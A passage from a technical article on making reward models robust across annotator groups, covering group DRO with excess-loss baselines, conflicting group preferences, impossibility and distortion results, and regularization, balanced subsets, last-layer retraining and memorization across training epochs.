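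The method needs two rounds because choosing an architecture and scoring it on the same data would make the baseline too low. This is practical for small medical models but would take many training runs for a large reward model.

Training a single reference model on all groups with the average loss takes much less compute. But it can hide the failure that group DRO should fix. If the reference model has a loss of 0.90 on the 600 difficult safety pairs from the earlier example, a new model with the same loss has an excess of zero, so the group gets less weight than any group on which the new model has a higher loss than the reference. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference model affects the weights. On one of their datasets, they got better results by training a new reference model using the weights from the previous round.

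### What a bad estimate does

The margin in step 4 protects against setting a group's baseline too high, which would hide the group's problems. But it can also make the baseline too low, which gives the group too much weight. In a test on heart-disease data from four hospitals, one hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin cut its baseline from 0.238 to 0.076. Excess-loss training had a worst-group excess loss of 0.276, compared with 0.197 for plain group DRO.

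The researchers attribute this result to the unreliable baselines, but they also used those baselines to measure the excess. The order was reversed on raw loss, where excess-loss training had a worst-group loss of 0.558 and plain group DRO had 0.589. Each method did worse than the other on the quantity it was supposed to minimize, so the test is hard to interpret. Excess-loss training had a slightly lower worst-group excess on the two other medical datasets (0.264 against 0.275, and 0.165 against 0.177) and a clear advantage on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true floors.

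Clipping each token's excess loss at zero, as Xie and colleagues did, causes a different error. If the excess is +0.5 on half of a group's examples and −0.5 on the other half, the true average is zero, but the clipped average is 0.25. Groups with noisy losses therefore look worse than they are, which is the problem the baseline was meant to solve. The exponential update works with negative numbers, so clipping is unnecessary.

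### Two groups that want opposite things

Now suppose that annotators in a majority group choose the first of two responses with probability 0.8, annotators in a minority group choose it with probability 0.2, and the model isn't told which group a label came from. If the majority supplies 90% of the labels, a model trained on average loss predicts that the first response is chosen with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The table compares this model with one trained with group DRO and one that takes the group as an input. Tied scores count as half right.

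| Training | Prediction | Majority loss | Minority loss | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.14 | 80% | 20% |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| Group visible to the model | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 20% to 50%, but only by giving both responses the same score, so the model no longer ranks them. The first row matches what *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports for ordinary DPO, where reward margins grew during training for the majority's pairs but stayed negative and fell further for the minority's.

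Both groups here have a noise floor of 0.50, so training on the excess loss gives the same tie. Baselines matter when one group is more consistent than the other. The next table shows the predicted probability of the first response under each objective, again with a 90/10 mix.

| Majority preference | Minority preference | Average loss | Group DRO | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
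| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Whenever the two groups prefer different responses, plain group DRO predicts exactly 0.5. The excess loss favors the group with the more consistent labels. In the second row, the minority has the more consistent labels, so the model ranks the minority's choice first and accuracy in the majority drops to 20%. The result would be the same if the minority supplied only 1% of the labels, because neither robust objective depends on group size. In the last row, both groups prefer the first response, and the robust objectives only make the model less confident.

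Real groups agree on many pairs. If the model can predict from the text which pairs they disagree on, it can give both responses in those pairs similar scores and still rank the rest.

### Conditioning, separate models or indifference

Ramesh and colleagues give the model the group as an input, which resolves the conflict if the deployed system can identify the user's group. The third row of the first conflict table shows the result.

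Developers can also keep several reward models. The difficulty is that each one has less data. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, reduce this problem by letting all users share most of the model. User $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i^\top \psi(x,y)$$

where everyone's comparisons help to train the features $\psi$, and only the short vector $\theta_i$ is personal. A new user needs enough comparisons to estimate $\theta_i$, but not enough to train a network. If even that is too much, Park and colleagues assign users to clusters and learn one reward per cluster. Larger clusters give more stable estimates but fit each member less well.

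The third option is to accept indifference, which can still be useful. When two replies have equal scores, the ideal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. By contrast, the average-loss prediction of 0.74 corresponds to a score difference of 1.05. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the ideal policy would then multiply the odds of the majority's reply by about 35,000. Indifference works less well for best-of-N sampling, where a small score difference caused by something unrelated, such as a preference for length, would decide which reply wins.

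*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) notes that a single policy for everyone is sometimes better, for example when the system cannot identify a user's type or when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

### The impossibility result for a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward fitted with the average loss cannot match every group, even with unlimited data. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the feedback and $p_u$ its preference probabilities. The loss is lowest when the model predicts the weighted average $\sum_u \eta_u p_u$, which is how the example arrived at 0.74. A group whose own probabilities differ from this average needs different reward parameters. Because Bradley-Terry probabilities can change only so fast as the parameters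 change, a gap in probabilities implies a minimum gap in parameters:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^*$ are the shared parameters, $\phi_u^*$ are the parameters that fit group $u$, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features. The term $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. It equals the total variation distance from $u$ to some other group $j$, minus the largest distance from any remaining group to $j$. The bound grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

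In the conflict example, $\epsilon$ is 0.6. If the model has one parameter, equal to the score difference between the two responses, then $D$ is 0.5. The lower bound on the minority's mismatch is 0.27, and the actual mismatch is 2.43. For the majority, the bound is 0.03 and the actual mismatch is 0.34. The bound is therefore loose. It also requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, so with several groups it covers only those that are the furthest from some other group.

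A second theorem extends the result to the policy. It gives a lower bound on how far a policy trained on the shared reward falls short of the best policy for group $u$, measured by that group's own reward.

The theorems assume average-loss training, but group DRO has the same problem. The two groups in the example need score differences of +1.39 and −1.39. A single reward can give only one difference, and the best compromise, zero, misses both by 1.39. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore learn a separate reward for each group and train the policy to raise the lowest group's expected reward.

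### What a shared reward ends up measuring

Shirali and colleagues show that when people's preferences differ, ordinary DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives in the dataset. The same holds for reward models trained on the average loss. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. In one of their examples, three equally common types of users score summaries as follows.

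| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so the trained model ranks it first. A's and B's strong preferences count barely more than mild ones, because the probability of a choice can't exceed 100%. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives appear in the dataset, so adding more copies of a third response can reverse the order of the first two, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

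Another result from Shirali and colleagues weakens the case for maximizing the lowest group reward. Preference data determines each group's rewards only up to a constant. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves its choices unchanged, but it can change which group has the lowest reward and therefore which policy is best. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this ambiguity. The objection applies to the max-min policy objective in *MaxMin-RLHF* but not to group DRO on the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on score differences within a group.

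Even the average reward is impossible to learn from anonymous comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility an alignment method can lose as a result. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(k \times \text{difference in utility})$, where a larger $k$ means more consistent choices.

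For example, let $k$ be 5. Suppose 60% of users give response A a utility of 0.4 and B a utility of 0, while the other 40% give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. A wins 53% of comparisons, so a reward model ranks it first. But B's average utility is 0.40, which is 1.67 times A's average of 0.24.

Some populations are worse. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

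$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is 2.53 when $k$ is 5. In the worst case, then, the policy achieves only 39% of the possible average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time, comes close to this limit for large $k$. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of roughly $k$ or more. When the policy has to stay close to a reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially with $k$, and for some ways of sampling the pairs it has no upper limit at all. These figures describe the least favorable populations, not typical ones. They also concern average utility, so a method with low distortion could still serve a minority badly.

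### Is a minority's disagreement an error or a value?

Without group labels, a 74/26 split looks the same whether it comes from two groups with opposite preferences or from one group with noisy labels. Someone has to decide how to treat the split, often before training starts. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares five ways of turning the same ratings into training data. One keeps every rating and another keeps only the majority's label, and each rests on a different assumption about what disagreement means.

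Two questions from Park and colleagues show why neither assumption is always right. "Which smartphone company is the biggest?" has a factual answer. If a minority of annotators gets it wrong, a majority vote removes the mistake, while group DRO could lead the reward model to score a true answer and a false one equally. The answer to "Which company is the best for making phones?" depends on what a person wants from a phone. Here a majority vote would discard a legitimate preference, and more careful labelling would not remove the disagreement.

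Developers can test whether the disagreement is systematic by giving the model the group as an input and checking whether held-out loss falls. In the conflict example, the average loss falls from 0.57 to 0.50, and the minority's loss falls from 1.14 to 0.50. If the minority's labels were random mistakes spread evenly over both groups, knowing the group wouldn't help. Developers can also ask the same people again, since preferences are more likely to persist than careless mistakes. But a group can also be consistently wrong, for instance because it misread the instructions. Neither test can distinguish a shared mistake from a shared value, so people who know the subject and the annotators have to make that judgment.

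Annotators may also misreport their preferences to pull the model toward their own view. Park and colleagues propose a way of charging annotators that makes honest reporting their best strategy. Group DRO makes misreporting more tempting, because even a tiny group can cancel out the majority. Capping the group weights reduces this power, but it reduces an honest minority's influence just as much. If the minority's weight in the example is capped at 0.3, the model predicts 0.62 and still ranks the majority's choice first.

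## Regularizing large models so that group weights matter

Group weights determine which groups a model fits worse when it can't fit all of them well. An overparameterized reward model is large enough to fit every training pair, including the mislabelled ones, so it may not have to fit one group worse to fit another better. All the group losses can approach zero together, and the same model then minimizes the average loss, the largest group loss and every weighted mixture of the group losses.

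Suppose training continues until the loss is 0.002 on the 600 difficult safety pairs from the earlier example and 0.001 on every other group, while the loss on new safety pairs of the same kind is still 0.90. The weight update uses only training losses, so it barely changes the group weights. With a weight step size of 0.01, a loss gap of 0.001 over 625 updates changes the ratio between two groups' weights by 0.6%. Almost all of the loss on new safety pairs is now the group's generalization gap, the difference between its loss on new pairs and its loss on training pairs.

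### Why the weights fade

The effect is easiest to derive when developers train only the linear last layer of a reward model. Let $d_i$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, so the chosen response scores $m_i = \theta^\top d_i$ points higher. When $m_i$ is large, a pair with weight $q_i$ contributes $d_i$ to the parameter update, scaled by about $q_i e^{-m_i}$. A pair with ten times the weight of another therefore has the same scaling factor once its margin $m_i$ is ln 10, or about 2.3 points, larger.

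If some $\theta$ ranks every training pair correctly, scaling it up lowers the loss further, so the leads keep growing. A difference of 2.3 points matters when typical leads are 3 points, but hardly at all when they are 100. Rankings depend only on the direction of $\theta$, which approaches the max-margin solution:

$$\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\; \min_i\; \theta^\top d_i$$

This formula contains no weights. Any weighting that keeps every pair's weight above zero ends with the same rankings as average-loss training.

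Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same effect in ordinary nonlinear networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs no clear relationship remained. Flipping 5% of the labels didn't restore the relationship, because the network fitted the wrong labels too. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached similar conclusions.

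*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account of the fading. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO, and also analyzed the squared loss. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every update is a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the examples exactly, so training ends at the same parameters under every weighting. By the same reasoning, GR-IPO's finite target would not prevent the problem. If the policy can hit the target on every pair, the group weights no longer affect the solution.

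A small amount of regularization doesn't help either. For very wide networks with a squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the regularized model's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized average-loss training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. They illustrated this with a linear model trained on six digit images. With an L2 coefficient of 0.1, average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a coefficient of 10, they reached different parameters, and the training loss stayed above zero. A penalty strong enough to make group weights matter should therefore keep the training loss noticeably above zero.

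These theorems assume a linear model or a very wide network, weights that converge to positive values, and no early stopping. Training can also take a long time to reach the limit. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the predictions of the models trained with the most uneven weights took over 100 epochs to stabilize, while BERT fine-tuning usually lasts three or four.

### Why memorization favors the shortcut

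Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, propose that large models generalize badly on the rare group because training favors whichever solution leaves the fewest examples to memorize. Near-zero training loss alone doesn't explain the problem, since a large model could reach that loss by learning the features that matter and memorizing only the mislabelled pairs.

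Suppose that 950 of 1,000 preference pairs agree with a shortcut such as flattery, 50 conflict with it, and a genuine measure of quality ranks 90% of each group correctly. A model that relies on the shortcut must memorize 50 pairs, while one that relies on quality must memorize 100. Training therefore favors the shortcut, and the model fits the 50 conflicting pairs perfectly without learning anything about new pairs like them. Giving those pairs more weight doesn't change how many pairs each model must memorize.

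In the linear case, memorizing an example requires a large weight on features unique to it, so a solution that memorizes more examples has a larger norm. The max-margin solution is the one with the smallest norm that still separates the data.

The researchers tested the idea by varying model size while weighting groups by inverse frequency. On the hair-color task, called CelebA after its dataset, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had a worst-group test error above 60%, although their average test error was lower. In simulations, increasing model size no longer hurt the worst group when the groups were balanced or when the shortcut was no more informative than the genuine features.

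Length is a weaker shortcut than the background in Waterbirds because it leaves more exceptions to memorize. In open preference datasets, a model that relied on length alone would have to memorize the 37 to 44% of pairs in which the longer response lost. In Waterbirds, only 5% of the birds of each type appear against the misleading background. Relying on a shortcut and memorizing the exceptions seems a greater risk when a cue agrees with nearly all the labels, or when several weak cues do so together.

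### What regularization did for classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues ran the best-known test of regularization with group DRO. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. Standard training lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. For the strong penalty, they raised the image networks' L2 coefficient from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they trained the image networks for one epoch and BERT for three. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first on the training data and then on the test data.

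| Task | Setting | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
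| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

The failure is clearest on CelebA. Under standard training, average-loss training and group DRO both fitted the smallest groups almost perfectly but reached only 41.1% accuracy on new examples from the worst group. With the strong penalty, neither method could fit all the training data. Average-loss training then fitted the rare group poorly, while group DRO kept that group's training accuracy high, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set.

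Regularization without a worst-group objective lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced it from 60.0% to 21.3% under average-loss training, and early stopping reduced it to 6.7%. When the model's capacity is limited, average-loss training uses it to fit the large groups.

The simple account doesn't explain the unregularized Waterbirds result, where group DRO was already almost 17 points ahead despite perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton found that weights still had some effect in networks with batch normalization, which ResNet-50 uses. But the CelebA network also used batch normalization, and the methods tied on that dataset.

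The L2 result also did not hold for BERT, the model in this experiment most like a reward model. Worst-group accuracy was similar or lower at all seven coefficients the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 10. Only early stopping helped on MultiNLI, so it is the better method to try first on a fine-tuned language model.

### Adjusting for group size

Even a well-regularized model can generalize unequally. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group behind on new data. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding an estimate of each group's generalization gap to its loss:

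$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right]$$

Here $C$ is a constant that developers tune. Like the baseline in excess-loss training, the added term affects only the weight update, but it raises a group's priority instead of lowering it, and raises it most for small groups. The two corrections address different problems, so developers could use both and update the weights with $L_g - b_g + C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Jo and colleagues use the same square-root scaling in their limits on shifts within groups.

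Sagawa and colleagues tried whole numbers from 0 to 5 for $C$ and compared worst-group validation accuracy. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 training images). A value of 4 overcompensated, improving small groups at the expense of large ones. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the generalization gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

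Developers can estimate a starting value of $C$ for a reward model from the gaps they measure. If the gap is 0.20 in the group of 600 pairs and 0.04 in the group of 13,200, then $C = 5$ fits both. The adjustment still needs regularization, because changing the weights has little effect when the model can fit every pair.

### Balanced subsets

A simpler method cuts every group down to the size of the smallest and trains on the average loss. In the example of 1,000 pairs, this leaves 50 pairs that agree with the shortcut and 50 that conflict with it. A large model that relies on the shortcut still has to memorize 50 pairs, but one that relies on quality now has to memorize only about 10, which favors relying on quality.

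On CelebA, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data this way. A large network trained on the subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on everything. Their average errors were about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger networks also did better on both measures when trained on balanced subsets, the reverse of what happened with reweighting. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples changed a network's predictions when weighting the loss did not.

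For the eight groups in the earlier example, a balanced subset would contain 4,800 of the 40,000 preference pairs. Developers have to draw it once and keep it fixed, because drawing a new subset every epoch would eventually show the model all the pairs, which amounts to sampling every group equally often. Discarding the other pairs probably does more harm with preference data than with hair color, since single human labels are noisy and a reward model has to cover many subjects. An average-loss run on the subset still takes little enough compute to serve as a baseline for group DRO.

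### Refitting the last layer

Developers can also balance the groups at the end of training. In deep feature reweighting, they first train the whole network on the average loss, then freeze every layer but the last and replace that one with a new layer fitted on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives the usual explanation for why this works, which is that average-loss training already learns good enough features for the minority groups, but the last layer relies too much on misleading ones.

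Some earlier experiments had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on two image and two text datasets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining did not beat average-loss training when the group balance was the same, but it did much better when the held-out data was more balanced. Methods that seemed to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by balancing the classes. Balancing classes doesn't help with preference pairs, because swapping the two responses turns one class into the other, so developers need group labels or a proxy for them.

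The choice of network to freeze also matters, so in *ProME* Wang and colleagues compare checkpoints only after refitting. Their full method also changes how the network learns its features. It averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy across several benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best competing method with the same access to group labels.

This is easy to try with a reward model because its last layer is a single vector. The difficulty is the small amount of data, since a balanced held-out set from the earlier example would have only 60 pairs in each of eight groups, or 480 in all. If the backbone outputs 4,096 features, the new layer could fit all 480 pairs perfectly, so it needs its own regularization penalty.

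Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that an ordinary L2 penalty can reintroduce the bias at this point. Rotate the features into uncorrelated directions, and let $v_j$ be the size of direction $j$'s contribution to the score and $\lambda_j$ the variance of the features in that direction. The penalty is then proportional to

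$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

A direction with 100 times the variance incurs one hundredth of the penalty for the same contribution. If response length accounts for much of the variation in the features, the penalty favors length. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling every direction to a variance of one, and it needs no group labels. Whitening improved robustness on simulated data and standard classification benchmarks. Rescaling can greatly amplify directions with almost no variance, so Holstege and colleagues use a stabilized estimate of the variances.

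Whitening also subtracts the mean of the features. For preference pairs, developers should include each pair in both orders when computing it. Otherwise they would subtract the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is what the last layer has to learn.

### Regularizing the embeddings

Another approach changes the features during training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) computes each group's mean embedding, where an embedding is the vector that enters the last layer. Differences between the means of groups with the same label but different backgrounds give a spurious direction, and differences between the means of groups with the same background but different labels give a core direction. The method adds a term to the worst-group loss that penalizes the classifier's alignment with the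 spurious direction and another that rewards its alignment with the core direction.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column repeats earlier results for comparison.

| Task | Embedding regularization | Group DRO, as reported by Park and colleagues | Group DRO, as tuned by Sagawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.2 | 78.6 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 91.4 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
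| MultiNLI | 76.8 | 76.0 | 77.7 |

The gain of almost 13 points on Waterbirds disappears against the better-tuned baseline, though the two papers' training setups differ. The method looked more useful when one group was missing from the training data. On a test with colored digits, it reached 59.6% in the worst group, compared with 44.1% for group DRO, which cannot give weight to a group without examples.

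Preference data has similar core and spurious directions. Suppose that quality adds a vector $u$ to the feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and that length adds $v$ when the annotator chose the longer response and $-v$ when they chose the shorter one. The two groups' mean differences are then $u+v$ and $u-v$. Half their sum is the core direction $u$, and half their difference is the spurious direction $v$. This holds only if the groups are alike apart from length, which is rarely true of real groups.

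### Applying the methods to reward models

Most of these results come from classifiers, so applying them to reward models assumes that reward models behave similarly. The main exception is *TPO*, where, on the smaller of the two models, altering the prompt embeddings during DPO helped the worst group much more than reweighting did. This result fits the theory that group weights have little effect in a large model, but poorly chosen groups could also explain it.

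| Method | Reward model version | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keep the checkpoint with the lowest worst-group loss on held-out pairs | Image and text classifiers |
| Strong L2 penalty | Weight decay | Image classifiers, with no gain on BERT |
| Size adjustment | Add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ in the weight update | Image classifiers |
| Balanced subset | Draw equal numbers of pairs from each group, once | Image classifiers |
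| Last-layer retraining | Freeze the backbone and refit the score layer on balanced pairs | Image and text classifiers |
| Embedding regularization | Penalize reliance on the spurious direction | Image and text classifiers |
| Embedding perturbation | Alter prompt embeddings during training | Preference pairs, with DPO |
| Low-rank adapters, label smoothing, score penalties | As described below | Analogy with the theory |

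The reweighting against style bias in *Patterning in Practice* showed that weights can affect some reward models. Label noise may help keep a reward model's loss above zero, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the noise in human preferences. But noise keeps the loss up only until the model memorizes the noisy labels, which depends largely on how long training lasts.

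**Early stopping** should use held-out loss, because training loss keeps falling as the model memorizes. Held-out loss is noisy for small groups, however. If the loss varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean over 60 held-out pairs has a standard error of 0.10, so a single high reading is a poor reason to stop. When groups have different noise floors, it is fairer to compare their excess losses.

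Weight decay normally pulls parameters toward zero, which also erodes what a fine-tuned model learned in pretraining. The penalty that Zhai and colleagues analyze instead pulls them toward their starting values. This may suit a reward model better, and the failed BERT experiment doesn't rule that out.

**Low-rank adapters** freeze the original weight matrices and train a small correction to each. Weight decay on an adapter shrinks the correction, which pulls the model back toward its starting point. The adapter alone is a weak safeguard against memorization. A rank-8 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters, more than the 40,000 pairs in the example, and developers usually adapt many matrices.

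**Label smoothing** treats each label as if it had a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10%, a pair's loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the chosen response scores ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than the rejected one. The group weights still don't matter if the model can fit every pair, because it can reach that lead on all of them, which is optimal under any weights.

A penalty on the size of the scores can restore the influence of group weights, depending on where it enters the objective. Suppose developers add $0.1\,(r(x,y^+)^2 + r(x,y^-)^2)$ for each pair, outside the group weighting, and the model can set every pair's scores freely. The optimal lead of $y^+$ over $y^-$ is then 1.6 points for a pair with a weight of 1 and 3.4 points for a pair with a weight of 10. If they put the penalty inside the group loss, the weight multiplies both the preference loss and the penalty,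 so it cancels and every pair gets a lead of 1.6 points.

To get around their result, Zhai and colleagues suggest several classification losses that are also meant to give small groups larger leads. They also suggest replacing the logistic loss with one whose tail falls as a power of the lead $m$, such as $1/m$. A tenfold weight then multiplies the lead by about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, and this ratio persists however long training lasts. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the same weight only ever adds 2.3 points to the lead.

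## Whether the failure occurs when reward models train for one epoch

Unregularized group DRO failed most clearly on the hair-color task, where an image classifier was trained on each photograph 50 times. A reward model usually trains on each preference pair only once or twice, and the labels are noisy, so its training loss may never approach zero. If the loss stays well above zero, the group weights should keep their influence without a strong regularization penalty. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this on a reward model, so the answer depends on theory and evidence from similar settings.

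### The case for a single pass

A one-epoch run computes each pair's loss before the model has trained on that pair. The loss therefore estimates how well the current model does on new data, as a held-out loss would. The model may memorize the pair afterwards, but this can't lower any recorded loss because the run doesn't use the pair again.

In a single epoch, each pair's loss is measured before the model has trained on that pair, so the weight update can respond to differences in loss between groups. In the earlier example, memorization left the ratio between two groups' weights almost unchanged. If first-visit losses were 0.90 for the difficult safety pairs and 0.55 for another group, and the gap persisted, the same step size would multiply the ratio by 8.9. The convergence theorem for the online algorithm also becomes more useful, because it bounds the worst-group loss on new data when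 every step uses a fresh pair, though still only for convex losses.

Label noise also keeps the loss above zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that its annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, the minimum loss would be about 0.45 nats. If they split evenly on some pairs and always agreed on the rest, it would be about 0.38 nats.

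The closest result for classifiers suggests the same thing. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO clearly helped BERT only with early stopping. But the early-stopped model still trained for three epochs, and its task had fixed correct labels.

A short run also leaves less time for the group weights to adjust. Fodeh and colleagues recommend starting group weighting only in the second epoch, since early losses can be high just because the model has learned little about the task. A one-epoch run would have to start the weight updates partway through, for instance after the first tenth of training.

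### Repeated responses within one epoch

Within a single epoch, a reward model can see the same response several times in different pairs. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, and each response appears in $K-1$ of them. Four responses therefore give 6 comparisons, with each response appearing 3 times, and nine give 36, with each appearing 8 times. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

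They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together in a batch, so that each response contributes to only one update. Validation accuracy and loss improved, and training took less compute because the model scored each response once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as common practice. The loss is averaged over each prompt's comparisons, so a prompt with nine responses doesn't outweigh one with four.

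Group DRO can undo this fix. If the groups depend on length, comparisons from one prompt often belong to different groups. For example, the best response might be longer than the second-best but shorter than the third. A sampler that draws pairs group by group would then scatter the prompt's comparisons across batches, and the model would train on the same responses repeatedly. It is safer to sample whole prompts and apply the group weights to individual comparisons in the loss. When groups depend on annotator or domain, all comparisons in a ranking belong to one group, so the sampler can draw prompts from each group directly.

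### What happens on later passes

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. With the ordinary loss, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. The researchers attribute the overfitting to responses that appear in very few comparisons.

In their simplest example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, but with response 3 only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring response 3. If it does, fully minimizing the loss puts response 3's score infinitely far above response 1's. One gradient step from equal scores avoids this error, because each score moves in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. Response 1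 has about 460 more wins than losses, while response 3 has at most one more win than losses.

Early stopping thus protects the model by leaving rare comparisons almost unlearned. If a small group's pairs have little in common with the rest of the data, one epoch is more likely to underfit them than to memorize them, so group weights could still help. Zhu and colleagues' remedy could counteract those weights. After each epoch, it replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the model's prediction, and labels on rare comparisons drift toward 50/50. This reduced overfitting in their tests, but it could also erase the information in a small group's labels.

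Other teams disagree about how much harm a second epoch does. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on Cohere's language model, describes heavy memorization in reward models and a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch. Cohere instead trained in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch improved accuracy in some configurations but a third brought no strong benefit. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, evaluation accuracy did not fall significantly even after five epochs.

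The results may disagree partly because of the metric, since accuracy can stay the same while overconfident scores raise the held-out loss. None of these results is broken down by group.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and of the English part of Community Alignment. They left each user's data out of five subsets so they could compare the model's predictions on a pair when it had trained on that user's data and when it hadn't. They call the difference counterfactual memorization.

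Training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as expected if the model had memorized the pairs. Validation accuracy peaked after the first epoch. By the end of the third, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The model used low-rank adapters with only 2% as many parameters as the full model, so adapters alone did not prevent memorization.

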